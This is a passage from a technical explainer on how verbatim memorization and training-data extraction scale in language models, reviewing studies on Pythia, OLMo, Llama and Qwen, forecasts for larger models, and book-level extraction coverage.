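The search works well on memorized text because a suffix can't deviate much from the model's top choices and still be probable. To reach a probability of 0.1% over 50 tokens, a suffix needs a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token, so it can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters assigned the exact suffix a probability of 14%. The exact suffix and the near matches found by the search had a total probability of at least 72%.

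The table gives extraction rates for three families. The sampling columns count a passage if the probability of a match is at least 0.1%.

| Model and training text | Greedy, exact | Sampling, exact | Sampling, within 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |
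| OLMo 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.25% | 0.69% | About 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 1B, Enron emails | 0.74% | 1.92% | About 2.8% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the share of each model's extractable passages that also match exactly.)

The rate rises with model size in every column, but by very different amounts. The OLMo 2 rates roughly double between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the Llama 2 rates for *The Great Gatsby* rise about eightfold or more between 13 and 70 billion. Other books don't all show the same increase. On the exact sampling test, Llama 2 70B reproduced 10.86% of passages from *Winnie the Pooh* and 0.31% from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

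Near matches added 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for the 70B model. For 80% of those 1,606, the search found no probability on the exact suffix. A typical near match differs from the original in the spacing around a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included several editions of the book.

The exact suffix's share of the total probability of a match, exact or inexact, can rise or fall as models grow. For a typical extractable email, it rose from 5% in Pythia 1B to 62% in Pythia 12B, but for Llama 2 and *The Great Gatsby*, it fell with model size. An exact-match test can therefore overstate or understate how much memorization grows with model size.

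### How much of the trend comes from predictable text

If larger models were just better at completing templates and other predictable text, extraction rates would rise with size even if memorization did not.

Prashanth and colleagues sorted the passages reproduced by Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. They set the threshold for recitation at six duplicates and classified only repeating or counting patterns as reconstruction. The models were trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. Reconstruction barely rose with size, because the smallest models could already continue such patterns almost as well as the largest. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of all reproduced passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Recitation made up the majority at every size.

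These rules recognize only two kinds of pattern, so recollection may include other predictable text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) read the rarest passages that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorized and found many examples of such text. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were slight variants of other text, 17% continued a sequence or repetition, and 8% combined common patterns. In some cases, a copy of the model saved before training on the passage could already produce it.

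This is strong evidence against the idea that these models often memorize text after seeing it once. It matters much less for the overall extraction rate, since the passages that Huang and colleagues read made up only 6% of those the model had apparently memorized. But it means that some of the growth in recollection could come from text that larger models are better at piecing together.

A direct way to correct for predictability is to run the same test on similar text that the model has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data ended and 5,000 from afterwards. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization.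 With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

The prompt needs the same kind of check. Some studies look for an artificial prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and count the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

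For 50-token suffixes, subtracting the rate on unseen text leaves the size trend almost unchanged. The near-verbatim study also ran its exact sampling test on unseen Wikipedia pages, and found no matches for OLMo 2 7B or 13B and a match rate of 0.04% for 32B. After subtraction, the rates for the 7B, 13B and 32B models are 0.69%, 1.02% and 1.57%. Pythia produced no matches on unseen emails at any size, and Llama 2 produced none on an unseen book.

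Counts based on short suffixes need a much larger correction. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses a stricter measure that accounts for how likely a model is to produce a suffix anyway. For four-token names, up to 90% of the extractable passages failed this test. The number that passed still rose with model size, but their share of all extractable passages generally fell. Raw counts of short matches therefore overstate how quickly memorization grows.

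Planting new text in the training data avoids much of this uncertainty. Huang and colleagues continued training partly trained Pythia models and, at fixed intervals, inserted passages published after the Pile's cutoff date. They measured the longest stretch each model could reproduce. A model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized longer stretches after 20 presentations than one with 160 million after 40. Copies of the same model saved later in training, which predicted text better, also memorized more than earlier copies.

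The experiment compares only two sizes, but it suggests why prediction and memorization are hard to separate. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in each passage, making them much harder to predict, the models usually memorized shorter stretches. A model that already predicts most of a passage needs to store fewer bits to reproduce the rest. So larger models can reproduce more text partly because each passage takes up less of their capacity.

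## Predicting memorization in a larger model

Extrapolating from the extraction rates of existing models to one ten times larger assumes that only size changes, but larger models usually get more training data as well. Even a correct overall rate wouldn't show whether the model will memorize a particular medical record. To make a better forecast, a developer has to consider how quickly models of different sizes memorize text, how much of it they later forget, and how often the text occurs in the training data.

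### Larger models need fewer repetitions

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first when given the true text before it. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorize 90% of it, even when the models had the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Larger models also memorized more before they began to overfit.

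This measure is much looser than extraction. A model can predict 90% of tokens correctly when given the true preceding text each time, and still be unable to reproduce 50 in a row. The measure also counts tokens that a model could have guessed. The team repeated the experiment on a corpus of 39 billion tokens, which was too large for several passes, so they scored each model on the batch it was training on. Larger models again improved faster, but much of that improvement could come from ordinary prediction.

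Random data removes the guessing problem. Nguyen and colleagues also used the 100,000 random strings from their capacity experiment to measure memorization speed. They ranked the strings and sampled the string of rank k with probability proportional to 1/k, so the first string came up 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. They recorded how many presentations each string needed before the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

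Rarer strings needed fewer presentations. In twelve-layer models, the number fell roughly in proportion to k^−0.7, so a string ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. The reason is that models memorize rare strings later in training, and by then they gain more from each presentation. The team derived a law for this speed-up:

1. Let r(t) be the number of bits a model gains from one presentation at training step t, and R(t) the sum of r over all steps so far.
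2. By step t, the model has gained about p × R(t) bits of a string that comes up with probability p. It has memorized the string when this reaches 100 bits.
3. Since p is proportional to 1/k, the model memorizes string k when R(t) has grown in proportion to k.
4. The string has then come up p × t times. If this number is proportional to k^−α, then t is proportional to k^(1−α).
5. Combining steps 3 and 4, R(t) grows as t^(1/(1−α)), so r(t) grows as t^β, with β = α/(1−α).

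With α at 0.7, β is about 2.3, so doubling the training time makes each presentation about five times as effective. One-layer models had an α of about 0.85, which gives a β of 5.7. This β is only a rough estimate, because small errors in α change it a lot when α is this close to 1. Within each architecture, models of all sizes had nearly the same exponent, but larger models kept accelerating for longer.

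To check whether the models had become better at memorizing, the team replaced all the strings with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The new strings had nothing in common with the old ones beyond their format, so the models must have learned something reusable about storing strings. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization.

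After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some strings after a single presentation. This doesn't show that language models routinely memorize a passage after one exposure, because the model had trained only on random bits, it memorized only some strings that quickly, and a string could count as memorized with ten of its 100 bits wrong. Huang, Yang and Potts found that most apparent cases of memorization from one exposure in Pythia were predictable text.

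### Where the speed comes from

In each transformer layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues tested what each of these parts does in their one-layer models. By the end of training on the second set of strings, the models had forgotten the first set. The team then restored the feed-forward parameters saved before the switch to the second set and kept the new attention parameters. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance, so the feed-forward network must have held at least part of it.

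Attention seems to identify which string the model is processing. A simple classifier could tell 1,000 new strings apart with more than 80% accuracy early in training when it used the attention outputs, but its accuracy stayed well below 50% when it used the feed-forward outputs. Models with attention disabled failed to learn the strings at all. The proposed explanation is that attention learns a reusable way of identifying strings, while the feed-forward network stores what comes next in each one. Larger models can pass more identifying information between the two parts, which would explain why they memorize faster. A simplified mathematical model of this process also sped up after a switch, and the speedup was larger with more attention heads.

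Better prediction of ordinary text can't be the whole reason larger models memorize more easily, because they also memorized random bits faster, and no model can predict random bits it has not seen.

### Larger models also forget less

Whether a passage remains extractable also depends on later training. Tirumala and colleagues trained each model once on a set of held-out text, then resumed normal training. The share of held-out tokens that the model ranked first fell quickly, then levelled off at a higher value for larger models. Tirumala and colleagues interpret the higher value as less forgetting. But a larger model would have ranked more of those tokens first even without training on the text, and the experiment doesn't correct for this.

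*Why Larger Models Learn More* gives better evidence. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted three-token examples of an invented comparison task. When they inserted 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models kept more of their gains until the next insertion, while smaller models lost most of theirs.

To find out why, they took the neurons most involved in the task and compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the parameters with the direction that would improve the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.10, where zero means the directions are unrelated, and it varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the average was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text interfered much less. The examples follow a rule that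 a model can learn, so this is evidence about rare patterns in general and only indirectly about verbatim passages.

*Don't Forget!* looks at verbatim passages directly. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) broke down how updates during Pythia's training changed the loss on a passage, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For each contribution to an update,

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the contribution) × (alignment),

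where alignment is a cosine between −1 and 1. A positive alignment means that the contribution improves the model's predictions of the passage.

In Pythia 1B, the alignment between a passage and its own updates was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with five or fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized. Updates from the rest of the corpus worked against the heavily copied passages, so the model kept losing them and needed further copies to restore them. Those updates had little effect on the rarer memorized passages. The opposing effect was weaker in larger models.

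Eichin and colleagues say that their results contradict the finding that larger models memorize faster. Their sampling may explain the disagreement. For each model, they sampled passages that the model had memorized by the end of training. The passages for larger models include harder ones that smaller models never memorize, so the comparison doesn't follow the same text across sizes.

### More data dilutes a fixed number of copies

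All of this would suggest more memorization if only size changed, but developers also change the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of size and corpus by training eight models, one for every combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion tokens, and a corpus with or without inserted text. The insertions included book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the original corpus.

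Random assignment makes this a stronger test than comparing published models. In an ordinary corpus, a passage with many copies may also be simpler or more widely quoted, so it's hard to know why a model memorized it. Here, only chance determined which items had 16 copies and which had none. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion model on every task, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task, again with the same number of copies. This comparison shows dilution under controlled conditions, whereas the OLMo generations that Chen, Han and Miyao compared differ in more than corpus size.

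A modest number of copies can still be enough. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens most of a biography, it supplied missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy if the biography had 16 copies. For the same size of model trained on 500 billion tokens, they tested whether its loss could distinguish inserted passages from obscure books from passages they had left out:

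| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Chance of ranking an inserted passage above one left out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% on this test, which detects traces of a passage that nobody could extract. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, for example, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on that passage, but verbatim reproduction began to rise only at 16 copies.

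Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The direction of the effect is clear, but they compared only two corpus sizes, which isn't enough to establish that only this ratio matters. If it did, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 copies in 500 billion. Adding data also dilutes a text when its number of copies stays fixed, but a popular poem or a software licence will usually gain copies as developers collect more of the web.

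### When the text appears

A longer training run also gives a model more time to forget. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, and inserted the text during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the insertions were spread over the whole run.

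Earlier work on Pythia found that a passage's position in the training data had no effect on memorization. Both results could be right. Hubble moved all the copies of a passage together, but if copies are scattered throughout the corpus, the position of one copy is a poor indicator of when the model last trained on the text.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. But all six models in their timing experiments had 1 billion parameters, and larger models forget less, so early placement could give less protection in a much larger model.

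### Which passages a larger model will memorize

An engineer worried that a large model will memorize specific passages might first train a small model and see which ones it memorizes. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested this approach on the Pythia models in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), using greedy decoding with 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations.

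They then used each smaller model to predict what the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the larger model also memorized. Recall is the share of the larger model's memorized passages that the smaller model also memorized. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the number of passages the smaller model memorized to the number the larger model memorized.

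| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Number memorized, relative to the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 160 million | 94.8% | 28.9% | 30% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

If a small model memorizes a passage, a larger one very probably will too, but the larger model may also memorize passages that the small one doesn't. Of every 1,000 passages that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized, the 1-billion-parameter model did not memorize 488. For someone trying to keep private text out of a model, failing to predict these passages is the more serious kind of error, because it is discovered only after the expensive training run.

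The number of memorized passages rises smoothly with size, but extrapolating even this curve is risky. Two formulas fit the counts for the four smallest models to within 5%. One adds a constant amount for each tenfold increase in size, and the other multiplies by a constant factor. For the 12-billion model, the first predicts 87% of the true count and the second predicts 142%. All the models were trained on the same data in the same order, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of formula.

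Testing the large model partway through training doesn't solve the problem either. Biderman and colleagues looked at the first 23 million training sequences, which every saved copy of the model had seen. A copy of the 12-billion model saved 16% of the way through training had a recall of only 50%. Recall reached 71% at 58% of the way through and 92% at 86%. By then, most of the cost of training has gone. (An early draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, which the published version corrects.)

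Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on all the data therefore takes about 12% as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model, and its recall was 55%. That is slightly better than stopping the larger model after 16% of its training. Biderman and colleagues recommend placing the sensitive text early in a small test run. But Hubble's timing results suggest that a model may later lose text it memorized early, so such a test could raise false alarms.

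### Better signals than a yes or no

Whether a smaller model reproduces a passage exactly is a crude signal because it doesn't distinguish passages the model almost reproduces from those it hasn't learned at all. Eichin and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the loss and the measurements from their decomposition, all taken from the model of interest at a single point in training. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, it correctly classified 88.3% of passages for Pythia 6.9B, compared with 77.3% for a classifier using only the loss. For Pythia 1B, the figures were 90.6% and 84.4%. Loss alone works less well for larger models because they also predict unmemorized text well.

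This is promising, but the sample had only 128 passages, and half of them were memorized. In real corpora, the memorized share is far smaller. If it were 1% and the classifier were right 88.3% of the time about both memorized and unmemorized passages, only about 7% of the passages it flagged would be memorized. The method also requires the developer to start training the large model, and its measurements would take too much computation to run on a whole corpus.

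Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that Biderman and colleagues had recorded as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. A forecast of exact reproduction can therefore look wrong only because the passage was close to the boundary between memorized and not memorized.

Forecasts work much better for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass over a million sequences. They trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize from measurements of the model before fine-tuning:

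- how far a file compressor could shrink the sequence;
- how well the model already predicted it, and how evenly across its tokens;
- how strongly one training step on the sequence would change the model, and how much it would lower the loss.

The study excluded sequences that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. For Pythia 1.4B, the classifier ranked a memorized sequence above an unmemorized one 90% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. In new samples, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk contained 92% to 99% of those the three tested models had memorized from general web text, but only 7% to 9% of those memorized from chatbot conversations. Even a good ranking produces many false alarms when memorization is rare. For web text, only about 6% of the sequences in the top 0.1% were memorized.

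Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. The largest model memorized 93% to 95% of what the smallest did, and much more. A classifier trained only on the smallest model's results still ranked sequences well for the largest model on web text (96.5%) and code (90.9%), but less well on conversations (73.4%).

In these experiments, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate by about 2.5 for conversations, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for web text. On all three datasets, a constant factor fitted better than the log-linear law from GPT-Neo. The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only five model sizes. For code, the 95% confidence interval for the factor is 1.4 to 5.2.

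The method doesn't carry over directly to a model trained from scratch, because its most useful measurements come from the model about to be fine-tuned, and no such model exists before pretraining.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The models in all these experiments are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, its total parameter count and the much smaller number of parameters active for any one token, and anyone predicting memorization from model size has to choose which to use.

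Total parameter count is probably a better guide to storage capacity than active parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts on invented biographies. It used less than 9% of its parameters for each token, but after 1,000 presentations its capacity per parameter was only about 1.3 times lower than a dense model's. The model was small and stored facts, so this is limited evidence about verbatim text in a large model. The speed of memorization could depend more on the active parameters, because each presentation updates only the experts that process it. A cautious forecast would use both counts and treat the difference between the results as uncertainty.

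### A worked forecast

The example is a dense model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and a passage with 16 copies spread throughout the corpus. The table assumes that the passage still has 16 copies when the corpus grows, and that the new text is about as repetitive as the old. Capacity is calculated at 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Change | Total storage | Extraction rate | Extraction probability of the passage |
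|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, same data | Rises; capacity goes from 3.6 to 36 billion bits (very likely) | Rises, perhaps two to seven times (direction very likely, amount uncertain) | Rises (likely, but some passages will be exceptions) |
| Ten times the data, same parameters | Stays level or falls; capacity is unchanged (likely) | Falls (likely) | Falls (likely) |
| Ten times both | Rises; capacity goes from 3.6 to 36 billion bits (likely) | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |

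The range of two to seven comes from Pythia and the fine-tuned Qwen models. Pythia 12B memorized 1.8 times as many passages as Pythia 1B. The forecast for a single passage is less certain than the forecast for the average. Pythia 12B did not reproduce about 7% of the passages that Pythia 1B did.

The last row is the most realistic case and the hardest to predict. Capacity per token stays at 0.036 bits. The larger model needs fewer copies to memorize the passage, but the copies are ten times further apart. Comparing two Hubble models would come close to testing this case, one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and the other with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, but Wei and colleagues discuss the effects of size and data separately.

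The assumption of 16 copies would probably be wrong for a widely copied passage. If the larger corpus contained 160 copies, the passage would be as frequent as before, and the larger model would be more likely to reproduce it.

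## Measuring how much of one book a model can reproduce

An average over a whole corpus doesn't show how much of any one book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *1984*, even though its average for Books3 was only about 0.6%. A model could reach that average by memorizing 0.6% of each of the collection's nearly 200,000 books, or by memorizing about 1,200 of them completely and nothing else. Copyright applies to each work separately, so it matters how memorization is spread across books.

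### Sliding a window through a book

To measure individual books, Cooper and colleagues computed extraction probabilities all the way through the text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book, with the first 50 as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix.
2. Compute the extraction probability of the suffix, assuming that the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens at each position.
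3. Move 10 characters forward and repeat, until the end of the book.
4. Keep every suffix with a probability of at least 0.1%, and mark all the characters it contains.

The share of characters marked is the extraction coverage. For any threshold t,

coverage(t) = characters in at least one suffix with extraction probability of t or more ÷ all characters in the book.

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so the procedure tests about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap heavily because outsiders rarely know how a developer divided a book into passages for training, and a model may reproduce a sentence from one starting point but not from another.

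Coverage gives higher figures than the extraction rate. A 50-token suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so each character lies in about 20 suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes. If exactly every twentieth suffix passed, the extraction rate would be 5% and the coverage 100%. In the near-verbatim study, Llama 2 70B reproduced 20.91% of passages from *The Great Gatsby* exactly at the 0.1% threshold, while its coverage of the book at the same threshold was 71.82%. Part of the gap between 0.6% of Books3 and nearly all of *1984* therefore comes from using different measures.

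Most of Llama 3.1 70B's measured coverage of *1984* is real memorization. Coverage is 81.19% at a threshold of 0.1% and still 54.39% at 25%, where about four tries are enough to produce any suffix counted. The 0.1% figure isn't closer to 100% because the Books3 file also contains an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorized.

### Results for 200 books

Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, little-known academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta. Ten of the models (Pythia 12B and nine Llama models) had Books3 in their training data. Since the sample is about 0.1% of Books3 and half of it is hand-picked, we can't use it to estimate how many books in the whole collection a model has memorized.

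Most models had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had higher coverage on more of the books than any other model, but its coverage was still below 2% for most of them. The text that models reproduced from these books was often a copyright notice, a publisher's address or a list of chapter numbers, all of which recur across many books. Coverage was much higher for popular books. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the Meta case.

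| Book | Model | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

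Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce about 3.6 times as much of *Harry Potter* as Llama 1 65B at the 1% threshold, and nearly ten times as much at the 50% threshold. The newer model also needs fewer tries for the parts that both can reproduce.

*Sandman Slim* is an exception to the rule that larger models memorize more. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B has more than twice the coverage of Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost six times its size. Cooper and colleagues cite this as evidence that the trend in average extraction rates doesn't always hold for specific works. But the amounts are tiny. In a novel of 500,000 characters, the difference of 0.14 percentage points would be about 700 characters, or three to four suffixes, which could easily be boilerplate. At the 1% threshold, the larger model has slightly more coverage. It seems safer to conclude that neither model has memorized the book than that the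 smaller one has memorized more of it.

### Coverage in smaller and larger models

Each generation of Llama models comes in several sizes, so comparing sizes within a generation removes some of the differences between developers. Meta has not released the training text, so outsiders can't confirm that two sizes were trained on exactly the same books. All figures in this table use the 0.1% threshold.

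| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 72.56% | 3.14% | 73.96% | 56.87% | 84.20% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 73.60% | 5.15% | 71.82% | 12.51% | 88.77% |
| *1984* | 67.27% | 7.24% | 71.21% | 16.21% | 81.19% |
| *The Hobbit* | 19.78% | 1.11% | 15.03% | 2.00% | 68.69% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.55% | 0.19% | 10.14% | 0.61% | 76.11% |
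| *A Game of Thrones* | 3.34% | 0.65% | 3.07% | 0.78% | 39.39% |
| *The Water Dancer* | 0.68% | 0.63% | 0.74% | 0.63% | 0.91% |

In the Llama 3.1 generation, the larger model has higher coverage of every book listed than the 8B model. Its coverage is 1.5 times as high for *Pride and Prejudice*, 5 times for *1984*, 34 times for *The Hobbit* and about 125 times for *Ulysses*. The ratio for *Pride and Prejudice* could not have reached 2, because the 8B model already covered more than half of the book. Coverage of *The Water Dancer*, a 2019 novel by Ta-Nehisi Coates, is below 1% at both sizes.

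This makes small models a poor guide to which books a large one will memorize. Llama 3.1 8B has almost the same low coverage of *Ulysses*, *A Game of Thrones* and *The Water Dancer*, but the 70B model memorized most of *Ulysses*, more than a third of *A Game of Thrones* and almost none of *The Water Dancer*. Small Pythia models were similarly poor predictors for single passages, with high precision but low recall.

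### Large differences at nearly the same size

Llama 3.1 70B has only about 8% more parameters than Llama 1 65B. If the log-linear law from GPT-Neo applied, at 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, the extra parameters would add about 0.6 points. But coverage of *The Hobbit* rises by 49 points and coverage of *Ulysses* by 75. Llama 2 70B has the same nominal size as Llama 3.1 70B, and its coverage of both books is also far lower. Size can't explain these differences, so something about the training must have changed.

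One possible explanation is the number of copies of each book in the training data. Meta added books from LibGen, a pirate library, to the training data for Llama 3, and popular books also circulate in many other places on the web. More copies would fit the pattern in the table, where coverage rises sharply for famous books and hardly changes for *The Water Dancer*. Coverage of some books in the sample even falls. For *Windfall*, a 2017 book about energy politics, it is 3.33% for Llama 1 65B and 1.15% for Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained its later models on much larger corpora, so a book whose copies did not increase would make up a smaller share of the data and should have become harder to extract.

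Cooper and colleagues say they don't know exactly what causes this memorization, and doubt that a relatively small number of duplicates could explain all of it. They also reject the idea that Llama 3.1 70B simply predicts all text better. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B has a lower average loss and better benchmark results, yet its coverage of *The Hobbit* is only 10.59%. That comparison is limited because Alibaba hasn't disclosed its training data, and Qwen may have been trained on fewer copies of the book. A better argument is that Llama 3.1 70B fails to reproduce most books that were in its training data, which shows that it isn't good at predicting all the text it was trained on.

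Coverage varies by a similar amount between models of about the same size from different companies. *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half of the sample, has 49.1% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. A publisher who knows only that a model has about 70 billion parameters therefore knows very little about whether it has memorized a given title.

### Ruling out chance and borrowed quotations

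A negative control is a test under conditions where the effect should be absent, such as a book the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 300 of these tests. For the Llama models, they used four books published in 2025, after training had ended. Lengthening the prefix to 800 tokens did not change the result for the novel described earlier.

Their other control was Phi 4, the Microsoft model that completed a biblical passage quoted in a book outside its training data. The book was Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 passed the threshold in only three other small parts, which also contain famous quotations, such as a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

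Phi 4 is a less clean control than a book published after the model was trained, because Phi 4's training data may include any number of extracts. Its coverage of *1984* is 5.09%. High coverage shows that a model has memorized the words, but not which copy it learned them from. This limit matters most when coverage is low. For example, seven large models all reproduced the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that are widely shared online.

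### Longer prefixes find more

Longer prompts had uncovered more memorized text in GPT-Neo, and Cooper and colleagues tested whether the same holds for individual books, using prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with the standard 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

The increase probably isn't due to the extra context making any text easier to predict, since the unseen books used as negative controls stayed far below the threshold even with an 800-token prefix. Longer prefixes also did not make everything in the training data extractable. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a stretch of about 45,000 characters stayed mostly unextractable for Llama 3.1 70B at every prefix length, and most of the book stayed unextractable for Llama 3.1 8B. So, at least for this book, the smaller model's low coverage isn't just a result of too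 short a prompt.

### Where to set the threshold

The 0.1% threshold is cautious, and a follow-up, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, shows how much memorized text it misses. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. For *The Hunger Games*, the later book was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. They removed quotations of older works from the later books, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest extraction probability among the remaining passages as the new threshold. They counted any passage in the earlier book that scored above it as memorized.

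For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, compared with 10⁻³ for the usual test. Coverage was much higher for three of the books:

| Book | Coverage at 0.1% | Coverage at the book's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.14% | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.21% | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.26% | 31.3% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed.

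Some of the added passages may not be memorized verbatim. The web is full of plot summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*, which could make its sentences easier to predict than those of a book nobody had yet discussed. Multiplying each token's probability by 1.26 would make a 50-token suffix 100,000 times as likely. But the threshold comes from the most predictable passage in the later book, so it is strict for ordinary passages. Coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6% with a threshold 100,000 times higher. The true share of memorized text is probably well above 10%, though the 68.5% figure depends on how well the two books match.

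Very little of this additional text could ever appear in practice. To have a 95% chance of seeing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at 1,000 per second would take almost seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per suffix, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* was 12.3% for exact matches and 18.7% when up to five edits were allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorization" should require both evidence of memorization and a realistic chance of producing the text. In unlearning, a developer who only wants to stop outputs could concentrate on the 12% to 19%, but removing what the parameters encode would mean dealing with far more of the book.

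### From fragments to a whole book

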